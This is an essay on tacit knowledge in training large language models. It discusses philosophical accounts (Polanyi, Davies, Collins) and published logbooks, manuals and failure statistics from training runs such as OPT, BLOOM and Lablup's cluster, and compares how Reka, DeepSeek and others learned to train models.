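In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) connect this to a dispute between Polanyi and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Polanyi thought people need a tacit sense of the solution before they can see a problem. Simon replied that a search needs only a way to produce candidates and a test that recognizes a solution. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, work much as Simon described. A network proposes moves or proof steps, an exact checker accepts or rejects them, and the network learns from the results.

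Simon also expected the search to be guided by rules of thumb that people could state, but nobody can state what guides the strongest systems. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part into the network's learned weights without removing it. Their paper promotes a memory design sold by a company that employs some of them, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the design.

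Diagnosing a slow cluster allows a similar test. If a program identifies the right machine and someone replaces it, the training steps get faster. The program could practise on deliberately broken systems and learn from whether the speed returns, without an expert having to explain anything. Testing whether a small loss was worth an interruption is much harder, because the company sees only the result of the choice it made.

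### Whether a language model can have tacit knowledge

A program that correctly identifies a faulty machine might have learned something general about faults or memorized a long list of cases. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a way to tell these apart, using a definition of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. Davies meant his definition to describe something between a rule that a system stores explicitly and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule.

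Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences do. The network's answers to inputs with the same meaning must also have a common cause inside it, so that one component leads to "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever its wording. Davies called this causal systematicity. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. Finally, all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower must share some property that sends them to the same component. Davies called this syntactic structure.

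Davies thought neural networks failed this last condition. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity that varies with the context, so the pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and no single pattern is common to both. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Because of this similarity, related inputs can go through the same processing even if their lists have no identical part.

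The evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it got a fact wrong, then restored one piece at a time to see which piece brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then overwrote an association there, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. The edited model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases as well, and mostly left unrelated facts alone. After one edit that put the tower in Berlin, the model described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to get there. A model that had memorized separate sentences should have changed only the sentence the researchers edited.

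Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some disturbed other facts. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not show where the model stores a fact.

Davies's definition could be useful for clusters because it suggests an experiment. A dead network adapter can slow one run by 30 percent and another by 3 percent. A diagnostic model might treat these as unrelated cases, or it might use the same component to recognize both. If altering a single component changed both diagnoses and no others, that would be some evidence that the model had learned the fault itself. It would need to have done so to recognize the fault when the slowdown is a tenth of the listed size.

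But Davies and Collins mean different things by tacit knowledge. The location of the Eiffel Tower is very easy to write down. Budding makes a good case that something like a rule can guide a network that doesn't store it in words, which answers one old objection to machine skill. The argument doesn't show that a network can acquire skills that people can't state, and Budding leaves aside whether the network's states count as knowledge in any stronger sense.

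### What nobody has written yet

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, take a much less favourable view of language models. They don't answer Budding, and they could accept most of Budding's argument, because their main concern is which knowledge reaches a model. They argue that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversation within small groups of experts. Models learn from written text, so they miss the newest and least settled knowledge.

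Collins once asked gravitational-wave physicists whether they would follow up a paper that attacked their method of detection. One praised it, saying, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still ignored it because they hadn't heard of the journal or the author and recognized a familiar kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne suggest that someone could count how often such authors cite one another but wouldn't know how much was too much. An engineer who decides which of forty alerts to ignore may be relying on similar judgment.

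They also return to the TEA laser, where the short lead began as one group's habit and spread through conversation before people described it in writing in terms of inductance. People keep writing down relational knowledge in this way, but they also keep producing more of it. If that is right, a model trained only on public documents will tend to contain more knowledge about older clusters than about the newest one. This seems to be their strongest point, and it also applies to human readers of those documents.

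Collins and Thorne's experiment is less convincing. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two goats. The host opens another box to show a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025, all 20 of the models they tried recommended switching and none mentioned the goat's value, while all ten people whose answers they counted mentioned it. They left out four other people's replies, but the contrast would still be large with those included.

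The models are more than a year and a half old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the puzzle once people had written about it, so their explanation is hard to test with any puzzle that is already public.

Collins and Thorne also say that language models fail on questions so new that nobody has written about them. This no longer holds in mathematics. Chuma and colleagues mention that an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample became public in July 2026. Collins and Thorne do accept that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the procedures so completely that progress means solving set puzzles. Mathematics with exact proofs may fit that description.

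Much of cluster diagnosis may also qualify, since everyone agrees on what counts as a faster training step, but there is no such agreement on how to decide whose run to stop.

The argument about speech is also weaker inside a company. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as part of the conversation when the writers already know one another face to face. A team spread over several locations probably does much of its talking in writing, and its employer could give an AI system those messages along with transcripts of its calls. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might pick up understanding in an expert community, as Collins did over 45 years among physicists, though like him it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They consider it dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled speech, because expert groups depend on limiting who takes part, but a company already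 limits who can post in its engineers' channels.

### Skills on paper and skills in the logs

Engineers' work leaves recorded traces such as logs, commands, code changes and chat messages. A program can learn from a trace as an example even if the trace doesn't explain the skill. The table below sorts some cluster skills by whether anyone has written them down and whether using them leaves a useful trace. The placements are illustrative, and a skill can move if people start writing down or recording more.

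| | Leaves a useful trace | Leaves little or no trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Written down** | Matching a large slowdown to its likely cause with a list like Imbue's. Logs show the symptoms and the repair. | Reseating a loose cable inside a machine. A service manual can give the steps, but no log records the feel of the connector. |
| **Not written down** | Sensing that 8.7 seconds a step is slow for this model. Logs hold the readings and the commands that followed. | Knowing from conversation which colleague's "it's probably fine" to believe, and when a small loss is worth an interruption. |

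These arguments give no reason to doubt that an AI system can learn to match slowdowns to causes on a list. The dispute over the cable is mainly about the role of the body, and it matters little for engineers who work through a screen.

Whether an engineer's sense that a step is slow can be written down or learned by a machine is more contested. Cowan and colleagues would ask whether anyone has tried to write it down. Collins's scheme gives no strong reason why a machine couldn't learn it, and systems like AlphaGo show that a program can acquire judgments nobody can state. The remaining doubt is whether logs contain the examples a machine would need. An engineer who looks at a strange reading and rightly decides to do nothing may not type any commands, so the log looks the same as if nobody had noticed.

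The arguments differ most over how engineers know whom to believe and when to interrupt a training run. Collins would say that this knowledge requires membership of the group, and Taber would say that it requires cues someone could eventually list. A company could try to find out who is right by recording its engineers' calls and asking them to explain their decisions, though engineers who know about the recording may stop saying whose judgment they distrust.

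## Published logbooks, manuals and fault records of training runs

Most of what engineers tell one another during a training run stays inside the company, but a few teams have published records of their runs. Some kept a logbook during the run and released it afterwards. Others wrote manuals for people planning their own runs, or published counts of their failures. These documents give some idea of how much of the skill people have managed to write down and what a reader could do with it.

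### Logbooks

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs in late 2021. The engineers on call kept a 114-page logbook, which Meta released in full. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that training was under way 52 to 59 percent of the time. The real share was probably higher, because the estimate treats the GPUs' best reported speed as their usual speed.

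Some entries are only a few words long. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes "We need to swap out 68." and "Node failure at ~1950 steps". A reader learns from the first that the team wanted to replace machine 68, but not why they suspected it, so the entry can't teach someone how to spot a bad machine.

The logbook is more useful for understanding the team's intentions, because they wrote down the purpose of each experiment, which the curves from a run don't show. They also noted that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, or about $2.50 per GPU, which explains why the engineers were in a hurry to restart.

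*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two months of training in about a page. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The paper also gives something close to a rule for handling a loss that diverges, meaning that the model's error climbs instead of falling. The team lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint, but it had to choose which checkpoint to use.

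The training software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor, adjusted during the run, so that small gradients would not round to zero. The engineers noticed that the loss tended to diverge when this factor crashed to zero and the activations (the model's internal signals) spiked in the last layer. So they restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit.

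A script can check whether the factor is at least 1, but predicting whether the activations will shrink requires judging where a noisy curve is heading. The engineers were presumably much better at this by the end of the run than at the start.

The team behind BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, kept a chronicle of its training in 2022. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, a shorter account for outsiders, says that the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models rarely gets any attention. The run used 384 GPUs in 48 machines. Before it started, the team found that the program froze when all 48 machines ran together, though it had worked at a smaller scale. One remedy was a setting that makes the program wait for each GPU operation to finish before it issues the next, and another was to split up the groups of parameters that the program updates together. The team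 had no time to find out why the waiting helped. A later team could copy the setting without understanding it, much as visitors to a laser laboratory could copy the metal frame around the capacitor.

BLOOM is a poor test of what people can do with documents alone, because its engineers had a lot of help from the developers of their two main software packages, at Microsoft and NVIDIA. These developers answered questions and gave what Hugging Face calls "experiential advice", and those at Microsoft spent many weeks on the project. The psychologists who repeated published experiments also had to ask the original authors for help, but they usually needed much less of the authors' time.

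Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Resources*, list the public logbooks they knew of and call them one of the best sources on unstable training. The list has six entries, all from 2021 to 2023, so the clusters they describe are now several years old. The list dates from February 2024, so it can't show whether companies have since stopped publishing logbooks.

### Manuals

Logbooks are arranged by date, so a reader with a slow run has to know what to search for. Imbue arranged part of its guide by symptom. It recommends plotting the speed of every batch rather than a smoothed average, because the shape of the curve often points to the cause. Sharp drops at regular intervals almost certainly come from checkpoints or evaluations. Similar drops at random times, perhaps every 15 minutes, probably mean another program is using the CPU on one of the machines. A run that starts at 30 percent of its expected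 speed and stays there may be slowed by a single machine with the wrong setting for direct transfers between GPUs and the network.

A newcomer could use any of these tips straight away. Other parts of the guide describe faults that few people would think to look for. Some of Imbue's machines had voltage problems only when their GPUs, network cards, CPUs, memory and disks were all under heavy load at once, which rarely happened outside a real training run. After the team rewired the network, almost every switch port reported a high temperature, in some cases above 70 degrees Celsius, although the switches weren't yet carrying any data. The data centre's staff helped the team discover that hot air was flowing back through gaps between the switches. A reader of the guide can now check for gaps before investigating the software.

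Imbue also published many of its health checks as scripts, though it warns that many are specific to its own set-up. It left out a script that tests the connections inside each machine because Dell had written it and Imbue couldn't share it, so a small piece of knowledge stayed concealed even though Imbue was trying to be open.

Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* sets out to cover the debugging that research reports omit. Tunstall's lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* adds that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Both mention a subtle bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which Tunstall says quietly damaged a run for days. About four years earlier, Meta's OPT team had lost some early runs to a bug in its own tensor-parallel code. The obvious lesson, to test this code before an expensive run, is easy to write down but doesn't help much with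 deciding what to test for.

A newer manual, Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), promises "do-this-not-that" advice from real runs on the laboratory's supercomputers, including advice on failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts. It is for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models, and it leaves the basics to talks given earlier the same day. A manual can be this brief only if its writers know what their readers already understand, so someone who knows language models but has never used a supercomputer would need a different one.

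### What the failure counts are good for

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 11 months of data on 4 million jobs from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 GPUs between them. Other teams have published totals for a single run. For example, according to Lablup, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours.

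These totals are easier to compare after dividing them by the number of GPUs and the length of the run.

| Model | What the team counted | GPUs | Events per 1,000 GPUs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Zhang and colleagues) | Restarts after hardware failures, partly estimated | 992 | about 12 |
| BLOOM (Hugging Face) | GPU failures | about 400 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Llama 3 (cited by Lablup) | Unexpected interruptions | up to 16,384 | at least 3.3 |
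| Solar Open (Lablup) | Training runs that ended abnormally | 480 | about 6 |

Meta's later figure of a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs works out at 5.6 failures a week per 1,000 GPUs. The teams counted different things on different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but most of the rates are fairly close. Someone planning a run on 2,000 GPUs could reasonably expect between 5 and 25 interruptions a week and hire accordingly.

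A failure rate also helps a team decide how often to save a checkpoint. Saving takes time, but so does repeating the work lost since the last save. A standard approximation for the best interval is

T = √(2δM)

where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. On the cluster in Lablup's report, a save took about 18 seconds during the main phase of training, and a run failed about every 56 hours. The formula gives 45 minutes. The team actually saved every 134 minutes, which cost about 2.2 percent of the training time in saving and repeated work. With the shorter interval the cost would have been about 1.3 percent. This is a piece of judgment that anyone can replace with a formula, though M is hard to know before the run has started, and published records from similar clusters are a good place to get a first guess.

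The counts are less helpful for deciding which part to suspect. GPU memory errors made up 39 percent of the failures that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, recorded on its clusters, while faults in the fast links between GPUs in the same machine made up under 2 percent. On Lablup's cluster, those links caused 5 of the 17 recorded failures, more than any other identified part. Lablup's sample is small, and the two companies detected faults differently. Still, an engineer who used ByteDance's ranking to diagnose failures on Lablup's cluster would have checked the most common identified cause nearly last.

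### Writing a rule for a bad machine

Lablup examined ten failures for a single metric that could identify a failing machine, but none of the 751 it started with was consistently the most distinctive across types of failure. In each case, an error code from the GPU's driver had already identified the machine and the time of failure. All 60 machines in the job were doing the same work, so the analysts could compare the failing machine with the other 59.

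The clearest signs of failure can differ even between two failures of the same type, so one detection rule for each type would not be enough. When a link failed in the machine called gpu071, for example, the number of interrupts (signals that a device needs the CPU to respond) dropped from about 300,000 per half-minute to between 70,000 and 100,000. A rule to remove any machine whose count falls to a third of its neighbours' could miss other failures. When gpu071 had another link failure three weeks later, its strongest signals were different. After a memory error in gpu096, the clearest signs were slow responses from the storage system and a burst of data leaving memory.

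More rules would catch more failures, but they would also produce more false alarms. The monitoring system took readings every 30 seconds, or 172,800 readings of each metric per day across 60 machines. A rule that was wrong once in 10,000 readings would raise about 17 false alarms a day, or 40 for every abnormal end to a run. With hundreds of metrics and only ten failures, it is also easy to find patterns that are due to chance. If each of 300 metrics had a 1 percent chance of looking odd at any moment, about three would look odd during a failure by chance alone.

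Many of the signals also appeared only at the moment of failure, so a rule based on them could help people find the failed machine quickly but couldn't warn them in advance.

Kokolis and colleagues describe a practical compromise in which Meta's clusters run overlapping health checks every five minutes, so that one may catch what another misses. On the larger cluster, 57 percent of failures in the connection between a GPU and its machine came without the matching GPU error code. The engineers adjusted the checks until fewer than 1 percent of successful jobs had a failed check. Serious faults, such as an unreachable GPU, stop the job at once, but for milder faults the system waits until the job ends. A commentary with the same title, *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, points out that this is easier for Meta because its researchers and the people who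 run its buildings work for the same company. An AI company that rents its cluster would have more trouble connecting the checks to everything else.

Lablup also counted how often each machine was left out of a large job. The cluster had 63 machines and a full job used 60, so three were always left out. Three machines, gpu074, gpu119 and gpu086, accounted for more than half of the exclusions. If the choice had been random, any three machines would have accounted for about 5 percent. Operators deliberately kept many machines out by giving them separate small jobs, and this explained all the time gpu074 was left out.

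Keeping a history of each machine and distrusting the ones with a bad record would be a more general rule than avoiding those three machines. The narrower rule would work well until someone repaired them, and would be useless on any other cluster. Imbue's experience supports the general rule. It expects about 3 percent of new machines to break every week, but says a few keep breaking in different ways until someone fixes them properly.

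Even the general rule depends on what the history includes. None of the three machines that Lablup's operators avoided most appears among the ten failures with error codes, while gpu071, which had three of those failures, was avoided less. At least two of the avoided machines had been slowing training down, which produces no error code. A program that relied on the codes would have put all three back into use. The operators may have been right to avoid them, but keeping a machine out of large jobs also gives operators no chance to see whether it has recovered.

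### From an eight-hour start to an eight-minute one

The storage bottleneck on Lablup's cluster is one of the few published incidents that a reader can follow from first symptom to repair. Small tests had missed the problem, but on 60 machines, loading the training data took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes.

The people who maintained the training program could see from its logs that it was starting late, but not why. The storage system was delivering data far below its limit, but its readings didn't show what the program was requesting. Each machine was receiving between 4 and 10 gigabytes a second, which looked unremarkable.

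The teams then put the readings from the program, the scheduler, the network and the storage system on one timeline. The program's developers had intended it to read the data in large continuous pieces, but the storage system instead received a flood of small requests for scattered pieces. The service that tracks file locations could handle such requests from a few machines but not from 60 at once. Processes were also waiting for one another to release files.

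To fix the problem, the developers divided the data files so that each process had its own, and the storage specialists changed how the system read ahead and made it delete files in the background. Loading then took less than eight minutes.

All of this was easy to write down afterwards. It had gone unmentioned because of what Collins calls mismatched salience. The developers knew what the program was meant to request and the storage specialists knew what kind of requests their system handled badly, but neither group had a reason to bring it up.

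### Six incidents compared

The table applies Collins's five kinds of knowledge to this incident and five others. The engineers didn't use his terms, so the labels are an interpretation of their accounts, and some are debatable.

| Symptom | What misled people | Cause and remedy | Missing knowledge | Could people write the lesson down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading took eight hours on 60 machines (Lablup) | Small tests had gone well, and each team's readings looked normal | Too many small requests; the teams divided the files and adjusted the storage system | Mismatched salience | Yes |
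| Speed sagged during a run and recovered after a restart (Imbue) | In theory, heat building up in the switches | Machines freed unused memory at different times; the team made them do it together | Unrecognized | Yes |
| BLOOM's training froze during an evaluation (stas00) | PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed the bug | Processes that load data blocked one another; the team stopped using them for evaluations | Mismatched salience | Yes |
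| The loss of a 104-billion-parameter model kept diverging (Hugging Face) | Other changes did help somewhat | The number format had too small a range; the team changed the format | Perhaps concealed | Yes |
| The loss of OPT-175B diverged repeatedly (Zhang and colleagues) | A different optimizer soon stopped making progress | Cause unclear; the team lowered the learning rate and chose restart points carefully | Ostensive | Partly |
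| A GPU corrected more and more memory errors, then disappeared from its machine (Lablup) | NVIDIA advises that people can ignore corrected errors | Probably failing memory; staff replaced the GPU | Unrecognized | Tentatively |

The team that later trained BLOOM spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model that failed completely. It used FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, so even the result of multiplying 260 by 260 is too big. The team trained BLOOM with much less trouble using BF16, which is less precise but has a far larger range. Engineers at NVIDIA and Microsoft also recommended BF16 after training a 530-billion-parameter model. If those engineers had learned this early enough, a published paragraph could have saved months of work, and the knowledge could fairly be called "concealed" in Collins's mild sense that nobody had put it in print. But Hugging Face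 doesn't give the order of events, and perhaps nobody knew until several teams had failed.

The lesson from the GPU that disappeared is also uncertain. The number of memory rows it had replaced with spares rose slowly at first, then jumped past 200 within a week and reached 254. NVIDIA's advice to ignore corrected errors may be right for most GPUs. Lablup's suggestion to watch for a rapid rise instead is sensible, but it is based on one GPU, and nobody confirmed that the errors were connected with the failure.

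Four of the six lessons are easy to write down, but the same may not be true of two-thirds of the engineers' skill, because people mostly publish incidents they managed to explain. Nobody found the cause of four of Lablup's 21 machine failures, and those four appear only in the total. For the same reason, the absence of uncognized knowledge from the table is only weak evidence that engineers don't rely on it. An engineer who sensed trouble, moved a job and couldn't say why would have little to publish.

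### What is left to judge after someone writes a script

Finding out why a training run had frozen used to take considerable experience. When one GPU fails to complete an exchange of data, the others wait and eventually report a timeout. In PyTorch, the software library many teams use for training, this timeout is described as a "catch-all" error because almost anything that makes a GPU wait forever can trigger it. Kokolis and colleagues note that the GPU reporting the timeout may be working correctly.

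*Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs*, from the same online guide as Bekman and Foreman's list, sets out part of this skill as written steps. The engineer attaches a small program called py-spy to each process to see which line of code it is stuck on. BLOOM's team had a script that did this on every machine, and ran it when training froze during an evaluation in May 2022. An engineer on the project, stas00 (2022), recorded in *[valid] deadlock workaround* that the output gave the team all the information it needed.

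Someone still had to interpret that information. A colleague, Daniel Hesslow, worked out that the processes were stuck in PyTorch's data loader and connected this with an old bug report. The bug was supposedly fixed, but other users had recently commented that it wasn't. Loading data without helper processes avoided the bug but slowed training, so the team did this only for evaluations and accepted the risk during training. The public note is a few lines long and refers readers to the full discussion in a Slack channel that outsiders presumably can't read.

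Imbue used a different kind of script to find the faulty machine when a job kept failing. For example, 48 machines can be treated as a grid of six rows and eight columns. The team ran a small job on each row and then one on each column. If one row and one column failed, the machine where they crossed was almost certainly the faulty one. This takes 14 small jobs and requires no knowledge of the fault itself.

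The method works best when only one machine is bad. If two bad machines are in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns fail, which leaves four machines that could be at fault, two of which are fine. If the fault appears only when all 48 machines run together, as BLOOM's did, every small job succeeds. An engineer then has to recognize that the test missed the fault, rather than conclude that the machines are fine.

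Imbue's health checks are meant to give a yes or no for each machine. One check compares every line of the operating system's log with a list of expected messages. The list replaces the judgment of someone who knows which messages are harmless, but only for messages that have already appeared. When a driver update produces a new message, someone has to decide whether it belongs on the list.

When to stop retrying a failed job may be the hardest decision to automate. The software on Lablup's cluster restarted failed jobs after about ten minutes. Lablup reports that this got training going again in 4 of 12 series of attempts, and compares this 33 percent with the 12.5 percent of manual starts that succeeded. But a series contained about six attempts on average. If each successful series reached training once, only 4 of the 61 automatic retries worked, or about 7 percent, which is lower than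 the manual rate. The software's main advantage was that it worked at night and on weekends. The median interruption lasted 1.9 hours when a retry succeeded and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job, though the first figure is based on only four cases.

In one series, the software restarted a job 30 times without success, although an engineer would probably have stopped much sooner and looked for a cause. Lablup proposes increasing the wait between attempts and responding differently to different error codes. In another case, staff had replaced some hardware but nobody had renewed the GPU licences, so fewer than 60 machines were available, and the software tried for hours to start a job that needed 60. Neither proposal would have solved this problem, but anyone who had heard about the replacement might have guessed the cause.

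## Company histories: newcomers, hiring and engineers on loan

In Collins's laser study, nobody had built a TEA laser from written sources alone. No researcher has interviewed the AI companies about how each learned to train large models. The closest evidence comes from founders' accounts, news reports and a criminal trial. The groups they cover had very different mixes of documents and experienced people.

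### Google researchers on rented clusters

Yi Tay left Google to help found Reka, a start-up that trained its own language models. Tay's *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* describes how much of that work was new even to people who had trained large models before. At Google, Tay had always used TPUs, the company's own accelerators, and the software for Nvidia's GPUs seemed completely alien. A colleague who had worked at Nvidia had to explain that NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, is pronounced "nickel".

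The GPUs also failed much more often than Tay expected. At Google, someone had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the job never failed. Tay wasn't sure whether TPUs failed less often or a dedicated hardware team had kept the failures out of sight. If it was the hardware team, Tay had spent years at a company that was very good at running clusters without learning how, because its researchers didn't need to know. In that case, a rival that hired one of them would not have gained the skill either.

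Reka rented several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips. Some had only annoying problems that an engineer could fix fairly quickly, while others failed every few hours. On some, the machines were stable but the file system was so slow that saving a checkpoint could time out. Clusters with the same type of GPU differed widely, even from the same provider, and Tay found it almost impossible to predict what Reka would get.

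Tay suspected that the competence of the people who managed the hardware mattered more than the chips. The comparison partly supports this, because clusters with the same chips had different results, but it isn't conclusive, since the clusters also differed in cabling and storage. Almost every cluster needed its own fixes, so a runbook from one would have been only partly useful on the next. Reka's team built monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system.

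Experience helped more with deciding how to train the models. Big companies test settings on a small model, keep the best and repeat the process on larger and larger models. Reka couldn't afford many of these trials, so the team changed many settings at once and relied on what Tay calls "gut feeling and instinct". Such instinct can greatly reduce the number of trials. If six settings have three plausible values each, there are 729 combinations, but someone who already knows the right value for four of the settings has only nine to try.

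Tay says Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year. In a later post, *Returning to Google DeepMind*, Tay adds that Reka's largest model ranked seventh on a public leaderboard in May 2024. The company had raised just over $100 million and had a technical team of fewer than 15 people.

A few experienced people can evidently do a great deal with limited money. It is less clear whether a team without them would have failed. Tay admits that some of the gambles were lucky, and start-ups whose gambles fail don't often write about them.

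### Huawei's engineers at DeepSeek

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, which it had trained on Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarizes a Financial Times report from that August on DeepSeek's attempt to train its next model on Ascend accelerators, made by the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese regulators had encouraged the switch. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to its office.

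So personal contact between skilled people was not enough, perhaps because nobody there had the skill DeepSeek needed. Huawei's engineers knew the chips, and DeepSeek's knew how to train a leading model on different chips. Huawei had some experience of training from its own Pangu models, but Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, point out that it had no leading AI lab to prove what its chips could do. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, had a visitor who had already made the measurement they wanted.

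The hardware may also have been to blame. The Financial Times report, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, cites industry insiders who said that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections and worse software. Its account of the visiting engineers relies on two people. DeepSeek may also have had an easier option than persisting with Huawei's chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the company was developing a new model on smuggled Nvidia chips by that December. A team with a second set of chips might reasonably stop after a few failures that another team would have to work through.

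The two companies kept working together and have since made some progress. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei said that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek didn't say which chips it had used, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says that V4 was still trained on Nvidia's.

In June, a team that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training teaches a model already trained on large amounts of data to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) names Huawei's partners as three research institutions in Shenzhen, not including DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's engineers weren't involved, other people had learned to do a substantial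 part of the job on Huawei's chips. But post-training a finished model is usually a smaller task than training one from the beginning, and the announcement came from the Shenzhen government, which had good reason to present the work favorably.

DeepSeek has also been publishing some of what its engineers know in the form of code. On September 30 it released Ascend support for several of its public tools, which help programmers write and run the small programs that do a model's calculations on a chip. On December 2, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), it published the code it uses to serve one of its models to users on Ascend. Other companies can now use these optimizations without working them out themselves. But the December code is for running a finished model, and DeepSeek reportedly failed at training one.

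DeepSeek reportedly plans to train on Huawei chips next, using the Ascend 950 for its V5 model in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a Chinese newspaper's report based on unnamed industry sources. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips, and *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the relationship as closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer. If the V5 run works, it will be hard to tell how much the engineers' two years of learning from each other contributed, because the chips and software will also have improved by then.

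### Google's documents in one engineer's hands

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, looks at first like the opposite situation, with many documents and very few people. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

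While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that he also told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. A founder seeking money has good reason to say this, so it isn't a serious estimate of how rare the skill is. It does suggest that he thought investors would pay for his expertise and wouldn't consider the documents enough on their own.

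A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

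Nothing public suggests that anyone built anything from the documents. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarizes a defence memorandum, which cites the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to make a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

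The case doesn't show that the documents were useless without Google's engineers, because Ding doesn't seem to have seriously tried to use them. The first indictment came in March 2024, about three months after he left Google, and a supercomputer also takes an enormous amount of money. The Soviet bomb project is much better evidence of how useful stolen documents can be, because a government put vast resources into using them.

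### Newcomers with public research

DeepSeek itself was once a newcomer, and its history suggests that a newcomer can get help from experienced people without hiring anyone famous. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes it as barely more than a year and a half old when R1 made it the leading AI lab in China, and ChinaTalk says it focused on "emerging talent". But according to Baptista, DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff before it turned to Huawei, much as the BLOOM team had relied on its software suppliers.

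The best example of a group that relied mainly on public material comes from biology. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public. This counts against the idea that newcomers always need contact with the original team. But AlphaFold 2 was much smaller than a modern language model, and the academics had to reconstruct a scientific method rather than keep thousands of GPUs running for months.

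Epoch AI also mentions that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. It suggests that a breakthrough can encourage rivals by showing that something is possible, as Britain's bomb encouraged France. But these labs already trained large models, so they needed to learn a new method, not how to run a cluster.

| Group | Documents | Experienced people | Outside help | Outcome | Confounds |
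|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reka | Public research and software | Former Google researchers, mostly new to GPU clusters | Support of uneven quality from cluster providers | Competitive models in under a year | A founder's account; some luck |
| DeepSeek on Nvidia chips | Public research and its own | A young company that favoured new talent | Nvidia's technical staff | China's leading lab in about 18 months | Unclear where its engineers had learned |
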